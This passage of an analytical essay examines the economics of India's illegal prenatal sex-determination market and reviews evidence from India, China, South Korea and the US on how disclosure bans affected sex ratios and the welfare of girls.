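A family buys when the answer is worth more to it than the price (*v* > *p*), so a sale can take place whenever *v* is greater than *c* + *qL*. A disclosure ban works by raising *qL*, the expected penalty, until some families will not pay enough to cover it. The ban leaves *v* unchanged because it does not make sons less desirable.

The doctor near Delhi asked for 30,000 rupees, which the Associated Press put at about 15 times the cost of a legal scan, so a legal scan cost about 2,000 rupees. If an illegal scan cost him the same to perform, he would make 28,000 rupees on each sale. A conviction would take him off the medical register for five years, which would cost him 10 million rupees at an assumed income of 2 million a year. This leaves out the fine of up to 10,000 rupees, which is too small to matter, and prison, which would raise the loss. Selling pays as long as the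 chance of conviction per sale is below 28,000 divided by 10 million, or 0.28% (about 1 in 357). If he made one sale a week, the courts would have to convict him about once every seven years to make the business unprofitable.

The real chance seems to have been far lower. In 2011 the University of Bristol publicised an estimate that Indian families were aborting nearly half a million girls a year. About half of all tests show a boy, so that many abortions imply close to a million tests a year, and more if some parents continued the pregnancy after learning it was a girl. The 607 convictions under the PCPNDT Act from 1996 to March 2020 average about 25 a year. If the Bristol estimate held for the whole period, there was about one conviction for every 40,000 tests, and the expected penalty in the example falls to 250 rupees. Even if each of the 4,641 court cases had cost the accused as much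 as a conviction, the expected penalty would be only about 1,900 rupees, and some of those cases concerned paperwork.

Expected punishment therefore explains little of the 28,000-rupee markup. Part of the markup covers agents, drivers and other costs of secrecy. Much of the rest probably comes from a shortage of sellers, in which case the ban raises the price mainly because many doctors obey it. Most sonographers near a family may refuse to answer, from conscience or from fear of prison and disgrace, and the few who agree can charge what the family is willing to pay.

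Corruption reduces the loss from being caught. In August 2026 the Marathi newspaper Pudhari reported that someone had demanded 2.5 million rupees for not registering a case against a sex-determination network in Pune. Anti-corruption officers caught four people, including two police constables, after the demand was reduced to 1.5 million. If the doctor in the example could settle his case for 1.5 million rupees, selling would be profitable as long as the authorities caught him less than once in every 54 sales. Women who have acted as decoys told Mishra and Jain that people linked to the accused still call them years later, offering them bribes to withdraw their complaints.

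Maharashtra's health minister announced in July 2026 that a bill for the winter session would raise the penalty for sex determination by applying the state's organised-crime law, and would extend that law to families, according to Pudhari. The local medical council had objected to an earlier version, aimed at repeat offenders, because some cases arise from errors in documents. In the model, doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment. But when that chance is 1 in 40,000, doubling the loss adds only 250 rupees to the expected penalty. It also raises the bribe a corrupt officer can demand. Threatening relatives with harsher charges could also make them less willing to give evidence against the seller.

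A couple who aborts every female fetus until a test shows a boy needs, on average, about two tests and one abortion. At the Mandya prices, these cost 50,000 to 65,000 rupees. If doctors could legally disclose the sex at 2,000 rupees a scan, the two tests would cost 4,000 rupees instead of 30,000 to 40,000. The ban thus raises the cost for families who use the illegal market, but many of them compare the price with the cost of a daughter's dowry. According to the University of Bristol, advertisements in rural areas stressed that a scan cost far less than a dowry.

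Sellers adjust their prices to the customer, as the discount offered to Manisha suggests. Without such discounts, high prices would probably shut out the poor first. *India's Skewed Sex Ratio Puts GE Sales in Spotlight* (Wonacott, 2007) reported that an ordinary scan in one small town cost 8 dollars, or a week's wages, so a fifteenfold markup there would have brought the price to more than three months' wages. *Addressing Gender-Biased Sex Selection in Haryana, India* (Jejeebhoy, Acharya and colleagues, 2015) surveyed two districts and found only narrow differences between social groups in how often women had learned the sex of a fetus. The poor may still get less for their money, because the cheapest tests are often the least reliable.

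### What small scanners change

The registration rules depend on scanners staying where inspectors can find them. Portable machines are easy to move, and their price has fallen far enough for a small network to buy one. New and used scanners sell in India for between 200,000 and 5 million rupees, according to Mishra and Jain, and one campaigner told them that refurbished models are 60 to 70% cheaper than new ones. DNA's *Female foeticide* reports that portable machines imported from countries such as China cost less than 100,000 rupees online or at trade fairs.

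The ban on sales to unregistered buyers seems to raise the price without stopping the trade. In June 2025, after tracking online sales for two months, officials in Rajasthan arranged to buy an unregistered machine and arrested the man who came from West Bengal to deliver it. Medical Dialogues reported that such machines sell for up to 1 million rupees, five times the price of a basic legal model, though some of the difference may reflect quality. If the nurse's share came out of his fee, the radiologist in the guesthouse case kept 8,000 rupees per test. At that rate, he could pay off a 200,000-rupee machine in 25 tests and a 1-million-rupee machine in 125.

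A second machine also helps practitioners hide illegal scans from inspectors. The radiologist who scanned Manisha ran a registered centre in Jaipur, but inspectors there would have found no trace of the scans he did in a van with other equipment. Sumathi BG, an activist in Bengaluru, told Mishra and Jain that licensed practitioners commonly keep an additional portable machine and rent it out. The "silent observer", a device that stores images from registered scanners, cannot do much to prevent this. It fits only stationary machines, according to Down To Earth's *States turn to dubious technology for saving girl child*, and a clinic can switch it off because it plugs in from outside.

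Small scanners also let sellers with less to lose enter the trade. The 10 million rupees assumed lost in the example was all a radiologist's income. An impostor is not on the medical register, so he cannot be removed from it, which is the Act's strongest sanction. He still risks prison, but he can charge less than a doctor with the same chance of conviction. A homoeopathy doctor allegedly did the scan in the Kolhapur case, and in June 2026 police in Bihar arrested a man posing as a sonologist.

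These sellers are also more likely to be wrong, or to lie. A campaigner who worked on Manisha's case said the machine in the van did not fully work and that the radiologist "was deceiving people for easy money". Other agents show families a recorded video of another fetus on a laptop, sometimes without examining the woman. Even a random answer is right about half the time. A family wrongly told "boy" discovers the mistake at birth, but one that is told "girl" and ends the pregnancy may never find out. An operator who earns a share of the abortion fee therefore has a reason to say "girl", and the newspaper DNA reported that some did so when the fetus was male. The victims are unlikely to complain to the police, because the relatives who bought the test also broke the law.

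### Other states, other countries and blood tests

The PCPNDT Act bans the test in every Indian state, but each state runs its own enforcement, so a family that crosses a state border may reach a place where punishment is less likely. The activist Sabu George told Mishra and Jain that Maharashtra controls machine sales more strictly than Uttar Pradesh, Bihar or Rajasthan, and that couples often travel to other states to avoid detection. The journey adds to the family's cost, but a seller who faces less risk of punishment can accept a lower price.

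Agents from Haryana have taken clients long distances. PTI's *Teams from Haryana bust interstate sex determination racket in Bihar's Gaya* (2026) reports that two of the four people arrested in Gaya, several hundred kilometres east of Haryana, were Haryana-based agents. In a 2025 case reported by NewsDrum, a man from Karnataka whose wife had three daughters met an agent at a bus stand in Andhra Pradesh. Officials from both states then raided a nursing home there on a Sunday, having learned that it usually did the tests only on that day. Testing on only one day a week gives inspectors few chances to catch a seller, but it makes the time of the next offence easier to predict.

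Some of the people Jejeebhoy and colleagues interviewed thought Sonipat district had a worse sex ratio than Kurukshetra partly because it was closer to Delhi and Uttar Pradesh, where tests were easier to get. Others said distance would not stop a determined woman. Both views are local impressions, and the two districts also differed in their public-awareness campaigns.

Families can sometimes get the test legally by going abroad. A *New Scientist* report reposted as Newscana's *Technology driving rise in abortions of girls in India* (2015) mentioned clinics in Dubai that advertised to Indian families. The advertisements suggest that some families were willing to travel, but they don't show how many did. Only a small, wealthy group could afford such a trip for every test.

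A blood test removes the need to travel. Fragments of fetal DNA circulate in a pregnant woman's blood, and a laboratory can test them for Y-chromosome sequences, which normally only males carry. If it finds them, the fetus is very probably a boy. The woman can collect a few drops of blood at home and post them, so no one in her country has to own a scanner or say anything illegal. Mainland Chinese agents have also sent blood samples to laboratories in Hong Kong. The result can come months earlier than with ultrasound. One kit on eBay was advertised as giving an answer at six weeks, when an abortion is simpler and few people outside the family know about the pregnancy.

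The price of these kits seems to have fallen. In 2008 India's health minister told parliament that American and Canadian kits were on sale in Punjab for 15,000 to 20,000 rupees (Indo-Asian News Service, *Pre-natal Tests on Net a Threat*, 2008). In September 2026 Vengattil, a Reuters journalist, found nine eBay listings for delivery to India, priced from 6.99 to 156.59 dollars (roughly 650 to 14,600 rupees). The cheapest is unlikely to include a laboratory DNA test, and a listed price may leave out the laboratory's fee. Still, the most expensive listing was below the lowest price reported in 2008, before adjusting for inflation. The World (2017) expected richer and better-educated families to have the easiest access to blood tests, and said these families were driving the rise in sex selection. Cheaper kits could make the tests available to more families.

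eBay removed the nine listings after Reuters pointed them out, and said that it already had controls meant to hide such products from Indian users. India's health ministry had sent Google two notices in August about searches that led to the website of Peekaboo, one of the brands. The searches still produced those links when Reuters checked a month later. The manufacturer said it did not sell the kits for resale in India and could not control what independent buyers did with them. None of this reveals how many kits reached Indian families, since a listing is only an offer and some sales take place outside large platforms.

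### What arrests reveal about the size of the market

No one has counted the illegal tests. The figure of a million a year comes from an estimate of missing births, which depends on the method used. Experts told Mishra and Jain that neither the government nor the enforcement agencies had made a sustained effort to measure the market. Sumathi said that registered cases were "not even one per cent of what's happening". She had no count to base this on, and her guess may be too cautious given the estimates above.

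Surveys are difficult because respondents would have to admit to a crime. Jejeebhoy and colleagues interviewed 1,101 married women who had at least two children. Among those who had a third pregnancy, 6% in Sonipat and 2% in Kurukshetra said they had learned the sex of the fetus. When the researchers asked whether the woman or anyone she knew had learned it, the shares rose to 23% and 16%. The direct question probably misses women who hide the truth, while the broader one can count the same case several times if many women know of it. Health workers, officials and charity staff guessed that between 1% and 50% of pregnant women had had a sex-selective abortion, a range so wide that even people close to the trade evidently did not know its size.

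Police reports give some idea of the scale of a single network. The headline of South First's *Sex determination in Mandya* attributes around 1,000 abortions to one group, which would imply about 2,000 tests if half showed boys. Such totals often come from interrogations early in a case, before any court has examined them. The same national total could come from either a few large networks or thousands of doctors who each sell an occasional answer, and these would call for different kinds of enforcement.

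Arrests are better evidence of how the trade works than of how big it is. They show that sellers use vans, private houses and farm buildings, and what they charge a stranger. But decoys can only catch people who deal with strangers. A doctor who tells a few trusted patients in a registered clinic may never meet a decoy, so arrests probably exaggerate the role of travelling networks. Arrests also depend on luck. The Pune investigation, like the one in Bagalkot, began with a video. According to the Free Press Journal, a medical superintendent received footage of an alleged test in May 2026, and police then booked five people and examined the role of several doctors. A parliamentary committee found in 2022 that 18 states had no cases, which could be because nobody sold tests there or because nobody investigated.

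An arrest also does not always remove the seller or the equipment. The Tribune's *Cross-border sex determination racket busted in Rajasthan; three arrested* describes a case spanning four states in which the main suspect escaped with the portable scanner. A doctor in Maharashtra resumed his practice while on bail and was later arrested again. In Mandya, police broke up one network in 2023, another appeared within months, and officials uncovered more in 2025. The police could not establish where the scanner had come from.

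## What the bans did to sex ratios

India's child sex ratio kept falling after the national ban took effect in 1996. The census counted 945 girls for every 1,000 boys under seven in 1991, 927 in 2001 and 914 in 2011. In April 2011 India's home secretary, G. K. Pillai, said that the measures of the previous 40 years had "not had any impact" on the ratio.

The figures do not prove him right. Measuring a ban's effect requires knowing what the ratio would have been without it, which nobody can observe. During the 1990s, families were also having fewer children and tests were getting cheaper. Manufacturers began producing ultrasound scanners in India around 1995 (Rastogi and Sharma 2020, *Unwanted Daughters*). If demand for sex selection doubled while a ban stopped a third of it, the ratio would still get worse. For the same reason, an improvement after a ban does not prove that the ban worked.

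### Maharashtra as a comparison

One way to estimate the missing figure is to find a place where the law did not change. Maharashtra, in western India, had banned prenatal sex determination in 1988 with a law very similar to the later national one, so the national ban changed little there. In *Does a Legal Ban on Sex-Selective Abortions Improve Child Sex Ratios*, Nandi and Deolalikar (2013) compared Maharashtra with states where the ban was new, using data on more than half a million villages and about 1,450 towns matched across the 1991 and 2001 censuses.

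Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Consider the villages in districts on either side of Maharashtra's border, leaving out the sub-districts that touch it. On the Maharashtra side, the average ratio fell from 965.1 girls per 1,000 boys to 938.5, a drop of 26.6. On the other side it fell from 989.0 to 982.2, a drop of 6.8. Subtracting one change from the other gives the estimated effect of the new ban:

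(982.2 − 989.0) − (938.5 − 965.1) = −6.8 + 26.6 = 19.8 girls per 1,000 boys

The method compares each village with its own past, so lasting differences between the states, such as language and custom, cancel out. Maharashtra had a ban at both censuses, so its decline serves as an estimate of everything else that was pushing the ratio down. If those pressures were equally strong across the border, the ratio there would also have dropped by 26.6 without the new law. It dropped by much less, and the difference is the estimated effect of the law.

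Nandi and Deolalikar then adjusted for changes in literacy, caste, irrigation, schools, clinics and roads, and repeated the comparison for different areas. The table gives some of their results, in girls per 1,000 boys.

| Area compared | Change in Maharashtra | Change elsewhere | Adjusted effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villages in sub-districts touching the border | −20.3 | −13.5 | 13.1 (not statistically significant) |
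| Other villages in the border districts | −26.6 | −6.8 | 19.9 (weakly significant) |
| Villages outside the border districts, in Maharashtra and neighbouring states | −34.3 | −7.2 | 26.4 |
| All villages in the major states | −28.4 | −8.8 | 13.7 or 23.3, depending on the model |
| All towns in the major states | −40.9 | −28.7 | 13.9 |

They concluded that the ban added between 14 and 26 girls per 1,000 boys. (An earlier version, in Nandi (2010), *Essays in Human Development and Public Policy*, put the effect at 13 to 20.) By these estimates, India's ratio in 2001 would have been between 901 and 913 without the law, instead of 927, and the ban prevented between 44% and 59% of the decline.

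Nandi and Deolalikar also estimated that the ban led to at least 106,000 additional girls, a total that other writers often repeat. It looks about ten times too small. They estimated 81,500 additional girls in the villages, at 13.7 per 1,000 boys, and added a share for the towns. But 81,500 girls at that rate implies only about 6 million boys, and India had about 85 million boys under seven in 2001. Applying the rate to all of those outside Maharashtra gives about a million girls, or 150,000 for each year of birth. Sharma cites an estimate that Indian families aborted 480,000 female fetuses a year between 1995 and 2005. If both annual figures are roughly right, the ban prevented about one in four of the sex-selective abortions that would otherwise have taken place.

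All of this assumes that the other pressures on the ratio were equally strong everywhere. The same census figures allow a gloomier reading, in which the state with the oldest ban had the steepest decline. Scanners may have spread faster in Maharashtra than elsewhere, or its ban may have lost force as doctors learned to evade it. In either case, the estimate would include a benefit that the national law did not produce. Nandi and Deolalikar checked earlier trends in household surveys and conceded that the evidence was "not fully conclusive". At least one bias reduces the estimated effect, because some of the children counted in Maharashtra in 1991 were born before its ban, which makes the state's later decline look smaller.

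The weak result along the border also has two possible explanations. Nandi and Deolalikar attribute it to displacement. Before 1996, a couple in a Maharashtra border village could visit a clinic just outside the state, so the 1988 ban did little to restrict them. When the ban extended to clinics across the border, couples on both sides lost access at the same time, and a comparison between the two sides would show no effect. Later arrests fit this explanation, since they revealed that families had been crossing state lines. The other explanation is that the ban did not work. Villages a few kilometres apart are the most alike, which normally makes them the fairest comparison, and an ineffective ban would produce a weak result there.

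### Why other Indian estimates differ

A 2016 conference paper by Shreya Bhattacharjee found that Maharashtra's own ban had little impact, according to Das Gupta. The two findings can both be true because they concern different laws. The 1988 ban covered one state that people could easily leave, while the 1996 ban removed most of the alternatives. But the laws were so similar in content that a failure in Maharashtra makes a large success elsewhere harder to believe. Such a failure would also rule out Nandi and Deolalikar's explanation for Maharashtra's steep decline in the 1990s, since the state would not have been protected at either census.

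Rastogi and Sharma, two economists at Ashoka University, tested the result with better comparisons. They used the birth histories of about 235,000 women from a 2015–16 national health survey to study second and later children born between 1989 and 2002. They added Jammu and Kashmir, which had no ban until 2002, as a second comparison state, and also compared families within each state. Few Indian parents selected the sex of their first child in this period, so that child's sex was close to random. But parents whose first child was a girl were much more likely to use sex selection afterwards, so a ban that works should increase births of girls mainly in these families.

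Rastogi and Sharma found that in states where the ban was new, the chance that a later child was a girl rose by 2.5 percentage points in families with a firstborn girl, relative to families with a firstborn boy. A general decline in Maharashtra cannot easily explain this result, because it would have to affect the two kinds of family differently.

An increase of 2.5 percentage points and a gain of 14 to 26 girls per 1,000 boys are similar in size. If a third of all births are later children in families with a firstborn girl, and the ban changes nothing in other families, a 2.5-point increase in the share of girls among those births raises the overall share by about 0.8 points, for instance from 48.0% to 48.8%. That takes the ratio from about 923 girls per 1,000 boys to about 954, a gain of roughly 30. The remaining gap could easily come from differences in the data, since Nandi and Deolalikar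 counted children who were alive at the census, including firstborns, while Rastogi and Sharma counted births.

The gain came from poorer families. Among the poorest 60% of households, the chance of having a girl rose by more than 4 percentage points, while Rastogi and Sharma found no clear change among the richest 40%. They think wealthier families could afford illegal scans and abortions. *Sex-Selective Abortions, Fertility, and Birth Spacing* similarly estimates that among Hindu women with at least eight years of schooling, the number of sex-selective abortions over a lifetime rose by 6% between 1985–1994 and 1995–2006. This simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the ban had some effect on these women, but it shows that many of them still had access to sex-selective abortions.

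These results also have weaknesses. Only two states serve as comparisons, and one, Jammu and Kashmir, went through an armed insurgency in the 1990s that could have affected families in many ways. When Rastogi and Sharma compared births to the same mother before and after the ban, the effect was no longer statistically significant, although Sharma reports in later work that it holds up under this check. Even so, two quite different methods both show that the ban increased the number of girls, and state trends can't easily explain the second result. A modest effect concentrated among poorer families seems more likely than no effect.

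### China's campaign and the shift to first births

In the 2000s China tried to enforce its ban particularly among women pregnant with a second child. Its Care for Girls campaign began in 2003 as a pilot in one county in each of 24 provinces and was extended to the whole country in 2006. Officials punished clinics and also monitored these women. In much of rural China a couple could have a second child only if the first was a girl, so women in this group were under the most pressure to have a son. There were also few enough of them to monitor, since second births made up about a quarter of the total.

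*Changes in Sex Ratio at Birth in China* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2016) gives the census figures by birth order. Chinese ratios are expressed as boys per 100 girls.

| Birth order | Ratio in 2000 | Share of girls born, 2000 | Ratio in 2010 | Share of girls born, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 107.12 | 72.25% | 113.73 | 64.35% |
| Second | 151.92 | 22.76% | 130.29 | 30.05% |
| Third or later | 159.36 | 4.99% | 158.41 | 5.60% |
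| All births | 119.92 | 100% | 121.21 | 100% |

The ratio for all births is the average of the three ratios, weighted by each group's share of the girls born:

2000: 0.7225 × 107.12 + 0.2276 × 151.92 + 0.0499 × 159.36 = 119.9

2010: 0.6435 × 113.73 + 0.3005 × 130.29 + 0.0560 × 158.41 = 121.2

The sex ratio fell by almost 22 points among the monitored second births but rose by 6.6 points among first births, which were more than twice as numerous. Das Gupta concludes that the rise among first births fully offset the fall among second births, as parents arranged to have a son before the monitoring began.

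The arithmetic supports most of this conclusion. Jiang and Zhang (2021), in *Recent sex ratio at birth in China*, split the change in the overall ratio between 2000 and 2010 into parts, weighting each birth order by its average share of births in the two years. The improvement in second births lowered the overall ratio by 5.7 points, but the deterioration in first births raised it by 4.5, cancelling about four-fifths of that improvement. The overall ratio still rose because second births, which had a higher ratio, became a larger share of the total, adding 2.5 points. If the ratio for first births had stayed at its 2000 level, the overall ratio in 2010 would have been about 117 instead of 121.

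It is less certain that the monitoring caused the rise in the sex ratio among first births. Jiang and Zhang's alternative explanation is that more couples wanted only one child, so those who insisted on a son had to use sex selection in the first pregnancy. Das Gupta notes that the average number of children per woman fell only slightly, from 1.44 in 1999 to 1.37 in 2009. This is evidence against a sudden tightening of birth limits, but it does not rule out a change in what parents wanted.

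Comparing villages with cities helps separate the two explanations. Second births were much more common in villages, so the monitoring should have affected behaviour more there. According to figures collected by Jiang and colleagues, the ratio for first births rose from 105.65 to 113.62 in villages and from 108.88 to 113.44 in cities. If the cities' rise of 4.6 points reflects changes common to the whole country, only about 3.4 of the villages' 8 points could be due to the monitoring. Nandi and Deolalikar used the same method, and it has the same weakness here, because villages and cities may have been changing at different speeds anyway. The comparison suggests that displacement did occur, but that it was smaller than the national totals imply.

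The campaign may also deserve less credit for the improved sex ratio among second births. By 2005, when the campaign was still a pilot in 24 counties, that ratio had already fallen from 151.92 to 143.22, which was 40% of the decade's fall. Goodkind (2011) likewise found that China's overall ratio, adjusted for birth order, fell between 2000 and 2005.

Some of the census data may be wrong, because parents who wanted to try again for a son sometimes hid a daughter from officials or gave her away for unregistered adoption. If this became more or less common, the census would show a change in the sex ratio that never happened. *Trends in female-selective abortion among Asian diasporas* reports figures that do not fit the census account. First births in China became more balanced between 1999 and 2011, while among second children born after a daughter, the ratio fell from 677 girls per 1,000 boys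 in 2000 to 368 in 2006, then rose to 561 by 2015. The Chinese calculation therefore clearly illustrates how displacement can cancel a gain, but it is a weaker measurement of how much displacement the monitoring caused.

### Illinois and Pennsylvania

Several American states have banned sex-selective abortion because of concern about the practice among Asian immigrants. Das Gupta cites a 2015 study in which Arindam Nandi, Sital Kalantry and Brian Citro found no link between the bans in Illinois and Pennsylvania and sex ratios at birth among those states' Asian populations.

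These laws restricted abortion, whereas India's restricted disclosure. In Illinois, a sonographer could tell any patient the sex of her fetus, but a doctor could not perform an abortion knowing that the woman wanted it solely because of the sex. A woman could avoid the ban by keeping her reason to herself. Such bans restrict how people use information they can freely obtain, so their failure is weak evidence of what happens when the law withholds the information.

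The laws may also have had few sex-selective abortions to prevent. *Trends in female-selective abortion among Asian diasporas* found that the sex ratio of second births to Chinese-born mothers living abroad was close to natural, and that only third births were clearly skewed towards boys. With so few births affected, a law's effect would be hard to detect even if it worked.

### What happened to the girls

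Some girls born because of a disclosure ban will grow up in families that would have chosen not to have them. Their parents may spend less on them than on a son, or may keep having children until they have a boy, which leaves less for everyone. This is a serious concern. Das Gupta cites research showing that as sex-selective abortion became more common, fewer girls died young in Taiwan and girls' nutrition improved relative to boys' in India.

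Rastogi and Sharma found that after the ban, the share of girls completing the tenth grade in the affected states fell by 2.3 percentage points relative to boys, compared with Maharashtra and Jammu and Kashmir. The relative fall was 3.5 points for completing the twelfth grade and 3.2 points for entering university. Education could still have risen for both girls and boys, because these figures measure only changes in the difference between them. Again the effect appeared among the poorest 60% of households, where the gap in completing the twelfth grade widened by 5 points, but not among the richest 40%. Results were similar using either comparison state alone.

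The tenth-grade estimate is the most dependable of the three. People born after the ban were about 13 to 19 at the time of the survey, so most were too young to have entered university, and the university estimate depends on the oldest few birth years. A later effect partly benefits the girls. According to Sharma, women born under the ban marry later and are more likely to have jobs, perhaps because there are more women and husbands are harder to find.

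Researchers disagree more about health. In *Essays in Human Development and Public Policy*, Nandi found mixed effects on nutrition and vaccination. Because girls' health had not uniformly worsened, he judged that the law had improved welfare overall. His later paper, *The Unintended Effects of a Ban on Sex-Selective Abortion on Infant Mortality* (2015), used a household survey from 2002–2004 and found that the ban made female births more likely and generally did not change how often infant girls died relative to boys. A footnote mentions a small increase in girls' relative mortality in some additional analyses.

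Dasgupta and Sharma (2021) reached a different result in *Can Legal Bans on Sex Detection Technology Reduce Gender Discrimination*. (This is the economist Aparajita Dasgupta, not Monica Das Gupta.) They combined four national health surveys covering about 2 million children and compared brothers and sisters born to the same mother. They too found more female births, but the gap between girls and boys widened in infant mortality, height and weight for age, and length of breastfeeding. Comparing siblings removes many differences between families that could bias the results, which may be why the harm appears here. According to Dasgupta and Sharma, the harm in Nandi's data also appeared mainly when he compared children of the same mother.

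Dasgupta and Sharma later changed their explanation. In an article for the website Ideas for India, they reported that infant mortality rose by 26.6% in families with a firstborn girl, relative to those with a firstborn boy, and that both boys and girls in these families suffered. Sharma adds that the health gap between brothers and sisters in these families did not widen. Girls did worse on average because more of them were born into large, poor families. On this account, family size was the main cause, and outright discrimination played a smaller part in health than in schooling.

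The size of the mortality effect is hard to explain that way alone. Dasgupta and Sharma found that the ban raised the chance of a birth in any given year by 0.7 percentage points in families with a firstborn girl. That is 0.07 more children per family over ten years, a small increase to have caused a quarter more deaths. Either the additional children were concentrated in very vulnerable households, or something else was happening in these families at the same time.

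If the estimate is right, though, the harm is large compared with the benefit. At a rate of 6 infant deaths per 100 births, a 26.6% increase means 1.6 more deaths per 100. Rastogi and Sharma estimated the benefit at 2.5 more girls per 100 later births in the same kind of family. The evidence now favors some harm to schooling and health over none, but the size of that harm is much less certain than its existence.

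Mothers can also suffer when a daughter is unwanted. Das Gupta cites a study of Indian women that found poorer health among those whose first child was a girl, and a study from China that found women with a firstborn son ate better and had more say at home. Chinese legislators evidently expected such harm, because the law that prohibits sex selection also prohibits mistreating women who give birth to girls.

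### The latest ratios

India's latest national figures are the ones Justice Karol cited: 918 girls per 1,000 boys at birth for 2022–24, up from 896 in 2015–17. They come from the Sample Registration System, a government survey that records births in selected villages and urban areas, so part of any change is chance. For a sample with *b* boys and *g* girls, the standard error of a ratio *R* is approximately

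*R* × √(1/*b* + 1/*g*)

and the true value will usually lie within two standard errors of the estimate. If the survey records 150,000 births a year, a three-year average has a margin of about 5 girls per 1,000 boys in either direction, and the difference between two such averages has a margin of about 8. The survey selects whole villages instead of individual births, which makes the real margins somewhat wider. An improvement of 22 is still too large to be chance.

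Figures for single states are much less reliable. A state where the survey records 5,000 births a year has a margin of error of about 29 even over three years, so its ratio could appear to improve or worsen by more than the national gain without any real change. Experts told The Quint that only very large datasets, such as the census, can settle the matter, and India has not completed a census since 2011.

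China's 2020 census found 111.3 boys per 100 girls at birth, 6.8 lower than in 2010, according to China Daily's *China releases 7th population census data* (2021). Shine's *34m more men than women on mainland* gives the official 2010 figure as 118.06. Researchers usually use a higher 2010 figure of 121.21, from a longer census questionnaire, which makes the fall almost 10. Mei and Jiang (2021) argue in *Overestimated SRB and Missing Girls in China* that the older ratios may have been too high, in which case the real improvement was smaller.

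The annual surveys between censuses are too small to show whether China's sex ratio at birth has returned to normal. The 2019 survey included only 11,425 births, which gives a margin of error of about 4 boys per 100 girls. A result of 110 could mean a true ratio anywhere from 106, which is within the natural range, to 114. A national birth register covers more than 10 million births a year, so its sampling error is below 0.2. It draws on hospital records, and hospital staff have less reason than parents to hide a girl. In Jiang and Zhang's figures from this register, the 2020 ratio was about 111.2, almost the same as in the census.

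After 2010, unlike in the campaign years, the ratio fell among first, second and later births alike, so parents were not simply moving sex selection from one pregnancy to another. By 2020 the ratios for first and second births were approaching the normal range, but the ratio for third births, about one in eight of the total, was still very high. Jiang and Zhang attribute the fall to stricter enforcement, the end of the one-child limits and a weaker preference for sons, but do not estimate how much each contributed.

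## What happened when demand for sons fell

South Korea banned doctors from disclosing fetal sex in 1987, but its sex ratio at birth kept rising until it peaked in 1990 at 116.5 boys per 100 girls. The ratio declined gradually through the 1990s and was back to normal by the end of the 2000s. *Old Habits Die Hard?* (Yoo, Hayford and Agadjanian, 2016) reports ratios of 105.7 for 2012 and 105.3 for 2013. The Indian and Chinese studies estimate the effect of a ban while many families still want sons, whereas South Korea's ban stayed in force until most families no longer did.

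### Wanting a son and insisting on one

National surveys asked married South Korean women whether it was necessary to have a son. They could answer that they must have one, that having one was better than having none, or that it did not matter. The table combines figures from Das Gupta's 2017 paper and her 2021 slides, *Son preference and "missing girls" in Asia*.

| Survey year | "Must have a son" | No preference |
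|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 48% | 19% |
| 1991 | 42% | 28% |
| 1994 | 26% | 39% |
| 1997 | 25% | 39% |
| 2000 | 19% | 40% |
| 2003 | 17% | 43% |
| 2012 | – | 58% |
| 2015 | 6% | 65% |

Between 1985 and 1991 the share of South Korean women who insisted on a son was already falling, yet the sex ratio reached its peak. *The Decline of Son Preference in South Korea* (Chung and Das Gupta, 2007) attributes this to better fetal-sex tests, which made it easier for parents who still insisted on a son to act on that preference. Until the mid-1990s, the paper argues, this raised the ratio more than the fall in the number of such parents lowered it.

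The share of women who gave the middle answer, that a son would be better than none, rose from about 30% in 1991 to about 40% in 2003. Many women still liked the idea of a son but no longer thought one essential. In 2012 about 40% had some preference for sons, although the sex ratio at birth was normal. Either a mild preference rarely leads to an abortion, or the ban was stopping some of these women from acting on it. Yoo and colleagues consider it unclear whether attitudes or regulation brought the ratio down.

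### How much was enforcement?

In 1990 the health ministry suspended the licences of eight doctors convicted of performing the tests. The case received wide press coverage, and Das Gupta points out that a small country with a tightly regulated health sector can enforce such a ban far more easily than India or China. The government stepped up enforcement in 1994. The ratio fell after both dates, but 1990 is a misleading starting point because it was a Year of the Horse in the Chinese zodiac, which many Koreans considered a bad year for a girl to be born. The ratio would probably have dropped in 1991 even without the suspensions.

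The evidence that enforcement worked is stronger for the years after 1994. Between 1994 and 1997 the share of women who insisted on a son barely changed, but the sex ratio fell. Something else must have been keeping parents from acting on their preference, and the tougher penalties are an obvious candidate. Their effect is hard to measure, however, because the government also began a media campaign in the mid-1990s that warned of a coming shortage of girls. Both measures covered the whole country at once, so South Korea has no region like Maharashtra to compare with the rest of the country.

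Third and later births offer a test of the claim that enforcement caused most of the decline in sex selection. In 2002, fifteen years after the ban, there were still 141 boys per 100 girls among these births, so about a quarter of the expected girls were missing. Parents determined to have a son could evidently still find someone to tell them the sex and someone to perform the abortion, although South Korean law also prohibited most abortions.

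That figure shows that enforcement did not close the market, though it may still have had a smaller effect. In the early 1990s, when the ratio among third births passed 200, nearly half of the expected girls were missing, so the proportion roughly halved in a decade. The share of women who insisted on a son fell by more than half between 1991 and 2003. Falling demand could therefore explain the whole improvement, but so could a combination of falling demand and enforcement. The year 2002 was also another Year of the Horse, which may have made the figure slightly worse than usual.

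Yoo and colleagues' data on family size help to separate the two explanations, and show that demand for sons itself had collapsed. Under a ban, couples can still have another child in the hope of a boy. If the ban had merely frustrated a strong demand, mothers with only daughters should therefore have gone on wanting more children. In 1991, 29.7% of mothers with two daughters wanted or were considering another child, compared with 3.4% of mothers with two sons. By 2012 the shares were 5.6% and 3.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the youngest children of women who wanted no more, the number of boys per 100 girls fell from 159 to 107.

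The timing gives slightly more support to the idea that the ban had an effect. The ratio among these last-born children began to fall only in the late 1990s, several years after the ratio for all births did. A ban that made tests harder to obtain before families stopped wanting sons would produce this sequence. But the last-born ratio would have lagged anyway, because it covers births from the ten years before each survey, which took place 4.6 years before the survey on average.

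### Why fewer parents needed a son

In the traditional Korean family, a daughter married into her husband's household and supported his parents. Her own parents depended on a son for income in old age and for the rituals of ancestor worship. According to Das Gupta's slides, industrial and urban life weakened this arrangement. Families earned wages instead of inheriting land, and national health insurance and pensions, introduced from 1977, made old age less risky. In a city, a married daughter could live near her parents and help them as easily as a son could.

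Chung and Das Gupta compared the 1991 and 2003 surveys to estimate how much of the decline in "must have a son" came from people moving into groups that had always cared less about sons, such as city dwellers and the better educated. They attributed 27% of the decline to changes in education and urban residence, and the other 73% to changing social norms, meaning that women with the same education and type of residence had also become less likely to insist on a son. But the 73% is whatever education and urban residence don't explain, so it would include the effects of anything that reached the whole country, such as pensions or television. It could even include the effect of the ban, if outlawing sex tests persuaded people that choosing sons was shameful.

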